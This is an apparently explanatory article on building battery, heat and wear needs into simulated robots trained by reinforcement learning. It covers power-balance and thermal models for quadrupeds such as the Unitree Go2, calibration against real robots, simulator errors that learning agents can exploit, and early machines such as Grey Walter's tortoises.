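# Energy and Maintenance Needs in Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents

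## What it means for a learning agent to have bodily needs

Reinforcement learning is a way of training computer programs by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total over time. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, grasp and fly, and they do much of the training in simulation, where falls do no damage. An embodied agent is a learning program that acts through a body, physical or simulated.

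Physical bodies need upkeep because batteries run down, motors overheat, and gears wear out. Most simulated bodies have no such needs, so a program trained in one doesn't have to deal with them until engineers load it onto a machine. A small line of research, with roots in the cybernetics of the 1940s, builds these needs into the agent's world from the start. Proponents claim that bodily needs make an agent's behaviour more realistic and easier to control.

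### The learning loop

Consider the example of a battery-powered robot that carries parcels around an office building. The state is everything about the robot and the building that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, which parcels are waiting, which doors are open and how much charge the battery holds. The observation is the part of the state that the robot's sensors pick up. At regular intervals, such as once a second, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, such as a speed for each wheel. During training, a program called a simulator stands in for the physical world. It computes the next state and a reward, which here is 1 when the robot hands over a parcel and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training gradually shifts it towards actions that led to more reward.

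The quantity that training tries to raise is a discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, once for every time step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a parcel delivered 100 seconds from now counts for about 0.37 of a parcel delivered now, and one delivered two hours from now counts for less than one part in 10³¹. If the battery lasts two hours, a fully charged agent with this discount factor has practically no incentive to avoid running out of charge. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) uses a factor of 0.9997 per second for a simulated recharging robot, which raises the value of the parcel delivered in two hours to about 0.12 of one delivered now.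 The choice of discount factor therefore determines whether recharging is worth learning.

Training proceeds in episodes. Each one begins from a starting state and ends either at a time limit or in termination, as when the robot tips down a staircase. The time limit is only a convenience for the trainer, but termination cuts off all later reward, so the agent learns to avoid it. If an empty battery terminates the episode, that loss alone can teach the robot to recharge, provided that the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 for the parcels it would have delivered to matter.

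### What a standard simulated task leaves out

In a standard simulated task, the parcel robot's battery never empties, its bearings and gears never wear, and its motors never heat, so they deliver the same force in the fortieth minute as in the first. Every episode starts with a fresh body, so damage from one episode does not carry over to the next. Many simulated walking tasks subtract a small penalty for large motor commands, but the penalty affects only the score. A robot that ignores it keeps its full strength, even with a gait that would burn out a real motor in minutes.

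Simulations that include a battery usually model it simply. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot charges and discharges at constant currents, and their simulation ignores battery chemistry, ambient temperature and problems docking with the charger. These simplifications are reasonable for studying when to recharge, but they would make the simulation a poor predictor of how the same robot performs in a cold warehouse.

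Once a simulated body has needs, the state divides into two parts. The internal state contains variables describing the agent's own body, such as charge, motor temperature and wear. The external state covers everything else, including the robot's position, the parcels and the location of the charger. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical paper on how animals and machines might learn to regulate their own bodies, treat the full state as the combination of the two. Each part changes by its own laws, and resources in the outside world link them. The parcel robot can set its wheel speeds directly, but it can raise its charge only by driving to a charger.

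Yoshida and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two parts is less firm than it sounds. A cooling fan is part of the robot, for example, but it cools a motor only if the air in the room is cooler than the motor. In building a simulator, what each variable does matters more than which part it belongs to. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of internal regulation in artificial intelligence, separates internal variables that take part in control from passive telemetry. A motor temperature that the robot records for a technician, but that never reaches the policy, is telemetry. The opposite fault occurs when charge limits what the body can do but the policy cannot observe it. The robot then sees the same corridor before a successful trip and before a breakdown, and it has to estimate its charge from how long it has been driving.

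### Three ways a need can enter

A bodily need can be part of the physics that constrains the agent, a penalty or limit that the designer sets, or what the reward measures. Much of the confusion in the subject comes from mixing these up.

A bodily need can exist only in the simulated physics. The battery drains as the robot moves, and the robot stops when it is empty, but the reward still counts only parcels. Pfeifer and Scheier, in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter on robots that must look after themselves, describe a can-collecting robot that loses energy because of how it is built, whether or not it has any information about the loss. When the need is only in the physics, charge is useful to the robot only for the parcels it makes possible, so the robot won't necessarily preserve itself. Wawerla and Vaughan show that if late work is worth much less than early work, as in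 a rescue mission, the best plan can be to use the last of the battery on the job and never return to the charger. They also note that a robot's owner wants the work done and is indifferent to the robot's lifespan, which they regard as a key difference between robots and animals.

A cost or limit is something the designer adds on top. Candia-Rivera gives a general form for the cost:

reward = task reward − λ × (cost of leaving the preferred internal ranges)

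The weight λ sets how much the bodily penalty counts relative to the task reward. Candia-Rivera suggests that such a term may ensure that success at the task cannot make up for a severe internal breakdown. Subtracting a penalty does not guarantee this. If the penalty for an overheated motor is 5 points and λ is 0.1, the robot loses half a parcel's worth of reward for each overheating, and one extra delivery more than makes up for it. A hard limit prevents this trade by blocking any action that would overheat the motor. The penalty need not reflect any physical effect, since a designer can penalise simulated heat in a body whose motors work equally well hot or cold.

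The most thorough change is to base the reward on the agent's internal state. The designer picks a target value, or set point, for each internal variable and rewards the agent for moving closer to it. In the framework that Yoshida and colleagues review, the reward equals the fall in drive, a single number for how far the internal state is from its set points. Researchers call this homeostatic reinforcement learning, after homeostasis, the tendency of living bodies to keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar steady. Yoshida and colleagues present it as a way to determine which outcomes should count as good, which ordinary reinforcement learning leaves to the designer. That is a reasonable claim about animals, whose set points evolved, but a robot's designer must still choose the set points and the measure of distance. A parcel robot given only this reward also has no reason to carry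 parcels unless doing so somehow helps it recharge.

All three robots may drive to the charger at 20 per cent, but they behave differently when circumstances change. If the building will have no more parcels, the robot for which the battery is only a physical limit gains nothing by recharging. The robot with a penalty for low charge recharges until the penalty disappears, and the robot with a drive continues until it reaches its set point. If the reward for each parcel instead increases tenfold, the robot with the penalty runs its battery lower than before, because the penalty is now smaller relative to the reward, while the robot with a drive behaves as before. An experiment that adds a battery and changes the reward at the same time therefore cannot show which change produced the new behaviour.

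### Early machines and thought experiments

The idea that a machine could have needs is older than reinforcement learning. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat, four linked electrical units that acted on one another to keep four magnets near their central positions. It adapted because an upper level rearranged the lower one at random, as Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) explains, and Ashby did not credit it with any inborn tendency to organise itself. His larger contribution was to define adaptive behaviour, in *Design for a Brain* (1952), as behaviour that keeps certain "essential variables" within physiological limits. Blood sugar, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. The definition covers learned behaviour as well as reflexes. A kitten may walk straight into a fire, but an experienced cat sits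 at the distance that keeps its skin neither too hot nor too cold. Ashby's account describes a need in terms of a variable and its limits, without appealing to feelings or desires.

By December 1949, Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, was showing the press two small wheeled robots that responded to their own need for charge. He called them tortoises, and each had a light sensor, a touch contact and two vacuum tubes. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, they "danced" near a lighted hutch that held a charger and went in when the battery ran low. The brightness a tortoise sought depended on its remaining charge, so the hutch repelled it when its battery was full and attracted it when the battery was nearly flat. The need thus changed how the robot responded to what it sensed, and the robot did not have to plan its return. *The first biologically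 inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) concludes from the surviving newsreel that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering to give a straight run to the hutch. However, a long-exposure photograph of the robot Elsie, with a candle on its back, does show it finding its way in.

In 1961, the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda proposed but never built the Solitary Fungus Eater, a robot sent to a distant planet to collect uranium ore. It runs on a fungus that grows there. Every activity, including thinking, uses energy, and the robot dies when its store is empty. Toda wanted psychologists to study whole creatures instead of memory or perception in isolation, and Pfeifer (1994) later named a line of experimental robots after his invention. In reinforcement learning terms, the robot earns reward for ore but never for fungus, so its need to eat comes only from its physical energy limits. The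 difficulty is dividing its time between collecting ore and keeping itself running.

McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, describe a self-sufficient robot's activity as a repeating cycle of work, finding fuel and refuelling. A robot in this cycle can fail at its work even if it never runs out of fuel. Pfeifer and Scheier describe one that sits at its charging station so long that more cans pile up than it could ever clear. Although its battery is full, it has what they call an irrecoverable deficit. They define a self-sufficient agent as one that can avoid such deficits in both work and fuel. McFarland and Spier also studied a simple rule by which a robot chooses between two resources based on how short it is of each and the cues it senses. Wawerla and Vaughan credit the rule with solving the two-resource problem, but object that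 a robot following it only reacts, without looking ahead or accounting for what it loses by switching activities.

### What "realistic" and "controllable" mean

Behaviour can be realistic in the sense that it resembles an animal's, is true to the hardware, or is workable over a long deployment. Yoshida and colleagues have animals in mind when they report that their agents avoid risk and prepare in advance for a disturbance such as cold. A simulated robot could do both even if its motor model were wrong by a factor of two. Hardware realism depends on whether the simulated battery empties, and the simulated motor heats, at the same rate as the real ones. For deployment, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-term Autonomy*, expect service robots to operate for long periods without human intervention. They find data about the robot's own body, such as battery health, comparatively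 easy to model, and think that data about the changing surroundings matter more for long-term autonomy. A good model of the body may therefore not be enough for long-term autonomy.

A controllable agent lets an operator interrupt it, even in the middle of a recharge. It follows commands even when a need is pressing, so if it is told to clear a corridor at 10 per cent charge, it clears the corridor. It also stops acquiring a resource, such as charge or spare parts, when it has enough. Drive-based reward may help with this last requirement, because taking in more of a resource at or beyond the set point earns a negative reward.

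An agent that finds its own energy may be harder to interrupt or command. Pfeifer and Scheier argue that such an agent depends less on others and is to that extent more autonomous, and that greater autonomy means less outside control. Their example is that you can lead a horse to water, but you can't make it drink. They add that learning makes control harder still, because an agent with its own history changes in ways its controller cannot follow. However, they also argue that control depends on knowledge, so anyone who can read an agent's internal state and knows the laws by which outside influences change it can steer it completely. A robot's charge and temperature are far easier to read than a horse's thirst. The learned policy that turns those readings into action is much harder to interpret, and a controller would have to understand it to know the laws.

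Wawerla and Vaughan mention another kind of control, in which the owner adjusts the discount factor to fine-tune how the robot divides its time between work and charging. The owner can do this without hurry, but an operator who orders a robot with a nearly empty battery away from its charger needs it to obey immediately.

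## Modelling the battery and the cost of movement

The simplest way to give a simulated robot a battery is to subtract a fixed amount of charge at every time step. Standing still then uses as much charge as climbing stairs, and the agent can save energy only by finishing in fewer steps. It has no reason to rest, slow down or put down a heavy load, although all three can save energy on a real machine.

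For some robots, constant power draw is a close approximation. Abdelmeguid and Hasan (2026), in *Data-Driven Autoregressive Power Prediction for GTernal Robots in the Robotarium*, measured the power drawn by a small wheeled robot in a remotely operated laboratory at Georgia Tech. Over 26.5 minutes of deliberately varied driving, it drew 3.65 watts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.375 watts, and its motion explained only 16 per cent of the variation. A simulator that assumed a constant 3.65 watts would typically be wrong by about 10 per cent at any instant, but most of that error would cancel over a long drive. This is accurate enough for studying when such a robot should recharge, but not for modelling a legged robot, which uses power to hold itself up as well as to move.

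### Where the power goes

A legged robot's battery feeds electronics that run all the time, heat in the motor windings, and the mechanical work of moving the limbs. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, write this power balance for the Go2, a 16 kg four-legged robot made by the company Unitree. In slightly simplified notation it is:

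battery power = P₀ + Σ kτ²(1 + α(T − 25 °C)) + Σ τω

The sums run over the twelve motors. For each motor, τ is the torque (turning force) at the joint in newton metres, ω is the joint's speed in radians per second, and T is the motor's temperature. P₀ is the quiescent power, which the robot draws even when its motors are idle.

The Go2's quiescent power is 43.9 watts, which can be modelled as a constant unless the agent controls its own computing and sensing. *Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) models an onboard computer's power draw as increasing linearly with the processors' clock frequency. Components can also interact. In a constructed example in *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning* by Jamshidi, Cámara and colleagues (2019), a depth camera adds 3 units of consumption and localisation software adds 20, but running both adds 40.

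The heating term grows with the square of torque. For the Go2's hip and thigh motors, k is 0.494, so a torque of 10 newton metres produces about 49 watts of heat and 20 newton metres about 198 watts. The motors produce this heat even when the joints are still, so a robot standing in a crouch drains its battery. Copper's resistance also rises with temperature. With α at 0.00393 per degree, the same torque produces about 20 per cent more heat at 75 °C than at 25 °C.

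The coefficient k varies widely between robots. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) derives it from the motor's specifications, dividing the winding resistance by the square of the product of the gear ratio and the motor constant (torque per ampere). For the hip of Tytan, a 52 kg quadruped built at ETH Zurich, the paper's figures give about 0.095. Producing the same 10 newton metres therefore takes Tytan less than 10 watts, a fifth of the Go2's figure, so copying k from another robot can make an estimate wrong by a factor of five.

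The last term is mechanical power. A joint that applies a torque of 10 newton metres while turning at 3 radians per second delivers 30 watts. When the joint brakes, torque and speed have opposite signs, so the term is negative.

Many training set-ups use only part of this balance. A penalty on mechanical work alone is zero while the agent holds a deep crouch, and a penalty on squared torque alone does not increase with leg speed. Either can be adequate for mildly discouraging wasteful gaits, but neither can be used to determine when the battery runs out.

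### The cost of a metre

Ségas and colleagues walked a Go2 with a 5 kg payload until its battery was empty. With the policy they had trained to keep the motors cool, it drew 142 watts on average and lasted 174 minutes, which implies that the battery delivered about 412 watt-hours:

142 W × (174 ÷ 60) h ≈ 412 Wh

It covered 10.0 km, at an average of 0.96 metres per second. To compare this with robots of other sizes, engineers use the cost of transport, which is power divided by weight times speed. Robot and payload together had a mass of 21.2 kg, so:

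142 W ÷ (21.2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.96 m/s) ≈ 0.71

The electronics' quiescent power made up about 31 per cent of the draw, so walking more slowly does not necessarily save energy. At 0.96 metres per second, the robot used about 148 joules per metre, including 46 for the electronics. At half that speed, the electronics would use 92 joules per metre. The slower walk would use less energy overall only if everything else fell from about 102 joules per metre to less than 57.

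Vyas (2026), in *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface*, found that a simulated robot designed for the Moon used more energy when it walked slowly. On hard ground it used 382 joules to cover about 10 metres at 0.2 metres per second, but only 252 joules at 0.4, because at the lower speed its motors had to hold up its body for twice as long. Judging from the torques in Vyas's tables, these totals include motor heat but not the constant draw of the electronics. Including that draw would widen the gap. In the planning example that Jamshidi and colleagues use, by contrast, a wheeled robot uses 357 milliwatt-hours on one stretch of corridor at half speed and 628 at full speed. In a simulator that computes power from the balance above, the most efficient speed depends on the robot. If the simulator instead deducts a fixed amount of energy per time step, the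 fastest speed always uses the least energy, and if it deducts a fixed amount per metre, speed makes no difference.

The constant share of power consumption varies between robots and depends on what engineers count as constant. *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023) reports that a legged robot in a mock planetary mission drew 175 watts on standby and another 403 watts for walking, so standby took 30 per cent of the total. Bjelonic and colleagues split the cost of transport of ANYmal, a 53 kg quadruped, into 0.50 for electronics, 0.24 for keeping the motor drives switched on and 0.53 for locomotion. A policy that halved the locomotion component would cut ANYmal's total consumption by only about 21 per cent.

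### How many steps a charge lasts

Walking controllers commonly choose an action 50 times a second, so 174 minutes is about 522,000 steps. Vyas trains at 50 steps a second with a discount factor γ of 0.99, and Bjelonic and colleagues use the same γ. A common measure of how far ahead such an agent looks is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which here is 100 steps, or 2 seconds. In 2 seconds the loaded Go2 uses 284 joules, about 0.02 per cent of its charge.

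A policy with this horizon can still learn to walk efficiently if the reward penalises power use at every step, because the penalty is immediate, but it cannot learn that a detour now will leave it stranded in an hour. The horizon would span a whole charge only if γ were about 0.999998. A designer can avoid needing such a high γ by having a second policy choose where to go once a minute, since that policy makes only 174 decisions per charge.

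### From power to state of charge

The state of charge s is the fraction of the battery's usable energy that is left. At each step the simulator updates it by:

s ← s − PΔt ÷ E

P is battery power, Δt is the length of the step and E is the usable energy. With the Go2's figures, one step of 0.02 seconds lowers s by about 0.000002. Some programs use half-precision numbers to save memory on graphics processors, but these numbers have gaps of about 0.0005 just below 1, so a full battery's charge stored in that format would never start to fall. Storing the remaining energy in double precision avoids the problem.

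A battery's usable energy is less than its rated capacity. Bjelonic and colleagues tested their robots with packs rated at 907 watt-hours. ANYmal's endurance run began at 95 per cent charge and ended at 15 per cent, so it used 80 per cent of the rating, or about 726 watt-hours. A simulator that let the robot use all 907 watt-hours would overstate its range by a quarter. A simple fix is to set E to the energy used in a measured run and define s = 0 as the point where the robot stopped.

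This update treats the battery as a tank of energy that delivers any amount of power on request. In a real battery, internal resistance lowers the voltage as current rises:

voltage at the terminals = open-circuit voltage − current × internal resistance

A battery's voltage drops under load because of its internal resistance, an effect engineers call voltage sag. In a 30-volt pack with an internal resistance of 0.1 ohms, for example, drawing 142 watts lowers the voltage by about half a volt and wastes about 2 watts inside the pack. A burst of 1,000 watts lowers it by almost 4 volts and wastes nearly 150 watts. Protective electronics may then switch the robot off even though energy remains. Because the open-circuit voltage is also lower when the battery is nearly empty, a jump that succeeds at 90 per cent charge may shut the robot down at 10 per cent.

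The tank model is enough for steady walking. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (Nai, You and colleagues, 2025) treats voltage as constant within a test run when estimating a quadruped's consumption. But the model fails for fast movement. A running policy that Bjelonic and colleagues trained reached about 4 metres per second in simulation, but the real ANYmal peaked near 3 because its battery limited the current to 32 amperes. A designer who expects fast movement should at least cap the total current and reduce the available torque when the robot reaches the cap.

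Ageing lowers the capacity of a battery and raises its internal resistance. A Go2 pack that had lost a fifth of its capacity would still read 100 per cent after a full charge, but at 142 watts it would last about 139 minutes instead of 174. E can stay constant within an episode of a day or less, but in a simulation of months it has to shrink with use. The policy then needs some way of observing this loss, because the charge percentage alone no longer determines how far the robot can walk.

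### The charger

The simplest model of charging refills the battery wherever the robot is. The robot then doesn't need to save energy for the trip back to a charger, and that need is much of what makes energy a constraint. At 148 joules per metre, a loaded Go2 that is 500 metres from its charger needs about 5 per cent of a full charge to get back. Jamshidi and colleagues put charging stations at certain points on the map and let the robot charge only there. Their monitoring software checks whether the robot has enough energy to reach the station in its current plan, and triggers replanning if it doesn't.

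Lithium-ion chargers supply a roughly steady current until the battery approaches its maximum voltage, then hold the voltage and let the current fall. A simple model charges at full power up to a set charge level, then reduces the power in proportion to the charge still missing. Suppose a charger supplies 200 watts to a 412 watt-hour battery and starts to taper at 80 per cent. The first 80 per cent takes 99 minutes. Charging from 80 to 98 per cent takes another 57 minutes, compared with 22 at a constant 200 watts. An agent trained with the constant rate would underestimate the benefit of leaving early. If the robot always stays until the battery is full, a constant rate that gives the right total time is sufficient.

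Robots that share a charger may also have to queue. With these figures, a robot works for 174 minutes and charges for 156, so one charger can support about two robots, and with a third, robots have to wait. An hour's wait at the Go2's quiescent power uses almost 11 per cent of the charge, so a robot that arrives with less than that can run out in the queue. The simulator therefore has to track which robot is using the charger, and the policy has to observe this or estimate the wait.

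### Calibrating against a real robot

Ségas and colleagues estimated the terms of the Go2's power balance one at a time. They measured the quiescent power while the robot rested on a stand with its motors passive. They had it stand and walk under different loads and at different speeds, subtracted the quiescent and mechanical power from the measured total, and chose the k that best fit the remainder. The fitted balance was off by about 1.4 watts when the robot stood and 3.4 watts when it walked. To measure the effect of temperature, they compared the same splayed stance with cold and hot motors. That estimate was too imprecise to improve on the known value for copper, so they used the copper value.

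The electrical measurements were necessary. When the same group inferred all the coefficients from motor temperatures alone, the fit gave a quiescent power of 18 watts instead of 44. It still predicted temperatures well enough for the robot it was fitted on, but a battery model built on it would have been badly wrong.

Bjelonic and colleagues estimated ANYmal's power draw without a power meter. They let a full battery run down while the robot lay on the ground with its drives off, and again while it hung from a crane with its drives on but idle. They multiplied the fall in state of charge by the battery's rated capacity and divided by the time to get the average power in each condition. The accuracy of these estimates is limited by the accuracy of the robot's own battery gauge and of the rated capacity.

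A model can also learn to predict power use directly from recordings. Abdelmeguid and Hasan trained a small neural network to predict a robot's next power reading from its motion and its five latest power readings. The network explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the next reading, and its error in total energy stayed below 2.3 per cent on seven other robots. These results are less useful for a simulator than they look. The robot's power sensor updates ten times a second, but the recordings contain thirty readings a second, so most readings repeat the one before and are easy to predict. A simulator also has no real readings, so the network has to work from its own earlier predictions. Abdelmeguid and Hasan recommend using the network this way but report no separate error for it.

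How accurate the model must be depends on what it is used for. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) compares two walking policies on a real robot, using a weighted sum of positive joint power and squared torque as a stand-in for battery power. The policy with the lower sum also drew less measured battery power in 47 of 52 comparisons at matching speeds. In four of the five exceptions, the difference was only 7 to 11 watts. This is good evidence that such a formula can rank gaits, at least for these two policies. A state-of-charge model, however, must also get the number of watts right. The natural test of such a model is to drain a real battery with a gait that was not used in the fitting and compare the predicted and actual running times.

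### Errors that training can exploit

An engineer can tolerate an energy model that is slightly wrong in rare situations, but a learning agent may learn to seek those situations out. Training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that uses little energy only in the simulator.

A common error is to mix two meanings of torque. Ségas and colleagues estimate torque from motor current, so their figure includes the torque spent on friction in the motor's gears. A simulator without gear friction computes only the torque that moves the leg. If a Go2 hip motor produces 10 newton metres at 3 radians per second and friction takes 2 of them, the real joint uses about 79 watts, but the simulated joint, at 8 newton metres, uses about 56. Adding the missing friction to the simulator fixes this. To do so, Bjelonic and colleagues record about 20 seconds of leg movement in the air,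 then adjust friction, damping and inertia until the simulated joints follow the same path. They also warn that control gains in non-standard units distort the balance between the energy terms.

Braking causes larger errors. A motor that slows a limb can act as a generator, and the electronics determine how much of the energy it generates reaches the battery. The table gives the total draw for two joints, one with 50 watts of mechanical power and 10 watts of heat and the other with 20 watts of mechanical power and 5 watts of heat, under the rules that different research groups use. The figures leave out quiescent power and minor losses, and a negative number means that the battery charges.

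| Treatment of braking energy | First joint drives, second brakes | Both joints brake |
|---|---|---|
| All of it returns (Ségas and colleagues) | 45 W | −55 W |
| Joints are summed, then 30% of any surplus returns (Bjelonic and colleagues, Tytan) | 45 W | −6 W |
| Joints are summed, then none of the surplus returns (Bjelonic and colleagues, ANYmal) | 45 W | 15 W |
| No joint returns anything (Vyas) | 65 W | 15 W |
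| Each joint's total, heat included, cannot fall below zero (formula tested by Nai and colleagues) | 60 W | 0 W |

On level ground the choice matters less, because braking at one joint mostly offsets driving at another. Ségas and colleagues fitted their balance on a flat floor, where full return worked well. On a long descent, the same rule could recharge the battery at a rate that no one has checked. If the simulator also creates small amounts of energy when feet strike the ground, as approximate contact calculations can, an agent might learn to bounce in place to charge itself. A sensible test is to train a policy with stored charge as its only reward and no charger in the world. If charge ever rises on flat ground, the model is creating energy.

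Learned energy models have a similar weakness, since they are reliable only for movements similar to those in the recordings. Nai and colleagues trained a network to predict battery current from joint torques and speeds, then rewarded a walking policy for lowering the predicted current. They limited how far each round of training could change the policy, to keep it from drifting towards movements for which the predictions were wrong. They then ran the new policies on the robot, added the measurements to the data and repeated the process. Total battery power fell by 19 to 20 per cent at three speeds, compared with 4 to 8 per cent when the reward used a standard formula for mechanical power and resistive heat. A formula that ranks finished gaits correctly may therefore still miss much of the available saving when used as a reward.

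Jamshidi and colleagues guard against a related problem by using two energy models. Their planner uses a learned estimate of consumption, while the simulated battery drains according to a separate "true" model, which an outside evaluator picked at random from 100. The evaluator could also change the battery level without warning. Testing a trained agent on energy models not used in training would likewise expose a policy that depends on one model's errors.

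### What simulators supply

Nai and colleagues observe that the physics simulators on which much robot learning depends, Isaac Gym, MuJoCo and Bullet, concentrate on motion and forces and either omit power consumption or model it inaccurately. In practice, designers take joint torques and speeds from the simulator and compute power consumption themselves. Vyas does this in RaiSim, where the training penalty covers only torque and mechanical power, and then uses a fuller model of energy losses to analyse the finished gait. Bjelonic and colleagues include resistive heat and partial recovery of braking energy in the reward itself, but they measure the electronics' power draw on the real robot and leave battery voltage and current limits for future work.

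Gazebo, a simulator that engineers often use to test complete robot software, is suited to modelling energy use over a whole mission. Jamshidi and colleagues added power-simulation plug-ins to it, in which the battery drains at a set rate for each combination of speed and active sensors. This model leaves out joint torques, so a robot could not learn to walk efficiently from it. However, it is fast enough for mission planning, and its drain rates can come from a detailed walking simulation or from measurements on the robot.

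## Modelling heat, wear and the supply of parts

The Go2 that walked for 174 minutes with a 5 kg payload was running a policy that Ségas and colleagues had trained to keep its motors cool. When they ran a policy trained without regard to heat under the same load, the robot stopped after 19 minutes because a motor had overheated. It had been drawing 244 watts, so it had used about 77 watt-hours:

244 W × (19 ÷ 60) h ≈ 77 Wh

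If the robot's battery also held about 412 watt-hours, roughly 80 per cent of the charge remained. A simulator that modelled the battery but not the heat would have let the robot walk under this policy for 101 minutes, more than five times as long as it really could.

### How a motor warms up

The simplest thermal model treats a motor as a single lump with one temperature, T. Losses inside the motor heat it at a rate of Q watts, and heat escapes to the air in proportion to the difference between the two temperatures:

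C × dT/dt = Q − g(T − Tₐ)

Here C is the heat capacity, the number of joules that warm the motor by one degree. The thermal conductance g is the number of watts that escape for each degree by which the motor is hotter than the air, and Tₐ is the air temperature. At each step of length Δt, the simulator adds Δt × (Q − g(T − Tₐ)) ÷ C to the temperature. The motor stops warming when as much heat escapes as comes in, which gives its steady temperature:

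T∞ = Tₐ + Q ÷ g

With constant heating, the gap to that temperature shrinks by 63 per cent every C ÷ g seconds.

In the model that Ségas and colleagues fitted to the Go2, the heat capacity C is 421 joules per degree, and a front thigh motor loses about 0.27 watts per degree to the air when the robot walks at 1 metre per second. If the motor lost heat only this way, 10 watts of heat would eventually bring it to 37 degrees above the air temperature, with 63 per cent of that rise in the first 26 minutes. Moving air accounts for a third of the 0.27 watts per degree, so the figure falls to 0.18 when the robot stands still, and the same 10 watts would bring the motor to 56 degrees above the air temperature.

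A motor's heating depends on its temperature, because copper's resistance rises as it warms. Suppose the walking robot's thigh motor produces 10 watts of heat at 25 °C and keeps the same torque as it warms. In a 25 °C room it would settle 43 degrees above the air, instead of the 37 it would reach if its resistance stayed constant. Above about 12 newton metres, this one-lump model has no steady temperature, because each degree of warming increases the heating more than the cooling.

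Torque changes many times within a stride, while motor temperature barely changes. The thermal model can therefore update less often than the physics simulation, provided that it averages the squared torque. A torque that alternates between 10 and −10 newton metres averages zero, but it heats the motor as much as a steady 10.

In a compact leg the motors also heat one another, so the model needs a term for each neighbour:

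C × dTᵢ/dt = Qᵢ − gᵢ(Tᵢ − Tₐ) − Σ gᵢⱼ(Tᵢ − Tⱼ)

The sum runs over the parts that touch motor i. Ségas and colleagues use 13 nodes, one for each of the 12 motors and one for the robot's body. The strongest connection, at 0.335 watts per degree, joins the calf motor to the thigh motor beside it, and removing it made the predictions much worse. With all the connections in place, an extra 10 watts raises a motor's steady temperature by roughly 20 degrees, about half the rise that the single-lump model would predict. Each motor's Q includes heat from friction and idle electronics as well as resistive heat.

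The group fitted this network to two runs of more than four hours each on one robot. Across 21 other runs, including some with a second robot and payloads of up to 10 kg, the network's average error stayed below 1 °C. Doubling every heat capacity, conductance and heat source would leave the predicted temperatures unchanged, so the group used electrical measurements to set the model's scale.

A Go2 shuts down when any one of its twelve motors passes about 86 °C. The simulator has to track each motor's temperature, because an average would hide a single overheating motor.

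### Why temperature is a poor training signal

An extra 10 watts warms a Go2 motor by about half a degree over a typical 20-second training episode, but by about 20 degrees if it continues long enough. A reward based on the current temperature would therefore be almost the same for a gait that eventually destroys the motor as for one that doesn't, and it would vary between episodes mostly because of how hot the motors were at the start.

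The rate of warming responds to torque immediately, but a given gait heats a cold motor quickly and a hot one slowly or not at all. A reward based on the rate therefore scores the same gait higher the longer the robot has been overheating.

One remedy is to judge the rate by how close the motor is to its limit. Engineers do this with a control barrier function, a condition that limits how fast a system may approach a forbidden limit, more strictly the nearer it is. For a motor with a maximum temperature of T_max, the condition is:

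dT/dt ≤ κ(T_max − T)

The constant κ sets how conservative the rule is. If the rule always holds, the motor's temperature can approach the maximum but never exceed it, because the permitted rate of warming falls to zero there. Above the maximum, the right-hand side is negative, so the motor has to cool.

*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition with a maximum of 60 °C and a κ of 0.35. It gives no unit for κ, but the unit is presumably per minute, because at 65 °C the rule requires the motor to cool by 1.75 degrees per unit of time, which a small motor can do in a minute but not in a second. If so, a motor at 55 °C may warm by at most 1.75 degrees per minute, and one at 59 °C by at most 0.35.

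A controller that strictly enforces a barrier condition blocks or corrects any action that would violate it. Qian and colleagues only subtract reward in proportion to the violation, so the policy can still overheat a motor if the reward gained outweighs the penalty. They let the policy observe all twelve motor temperatures, and they started many training episodes with motors near or above the limit because the penalty would otherwise have rarely applied.

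They tested the result outdoors on a Unitree A1, another small quadruped, carrying 3 kg at 1 metre per second. With a policy trained without the temperature reward, the front-left knee motor overheated after about 7 minutes. With the new policy, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery was empty, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. The motors started at different temperatures in the two runs, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

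The group then looked for the cause in simulation, with an off-centre load. The new policy held the body higher, bent the joints through smaller angles and took quicker steps. The feet pushed on the ground about as hard as before, but a straighter leg needs less torque to support a given weight. This better posture also explains why the policy saved so much heat without slowing down.

### Caution that depends on temperature

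According to both of the later studies, Qian and colleagues' policy tends to keep its cautious posture even when the motors are cold, which does little harm on flat ground but makes stairs harder. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training one network to walk in two very different styles. When they added a thermal reward to a single policy and continued training it on difficult terrain, the robot ended up standing still, which keeps the motors cool. A designer who makes any bodily penalty too heavy can expect a similar result.

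Their solution uses two policies. They first train an ordinary walking policy and freeze it. A second one, the residual policy, observes the motor temperatures and adds a correction to each joint command:

joint target = default position + walking policy's output + correction

The reward penalises large corrections, so the residual policy learns not to correct the walking policy when the motors are cool. A second penalty, on the rate of warming, is negligible at low temperatures and grows steeply above about 50 °C.

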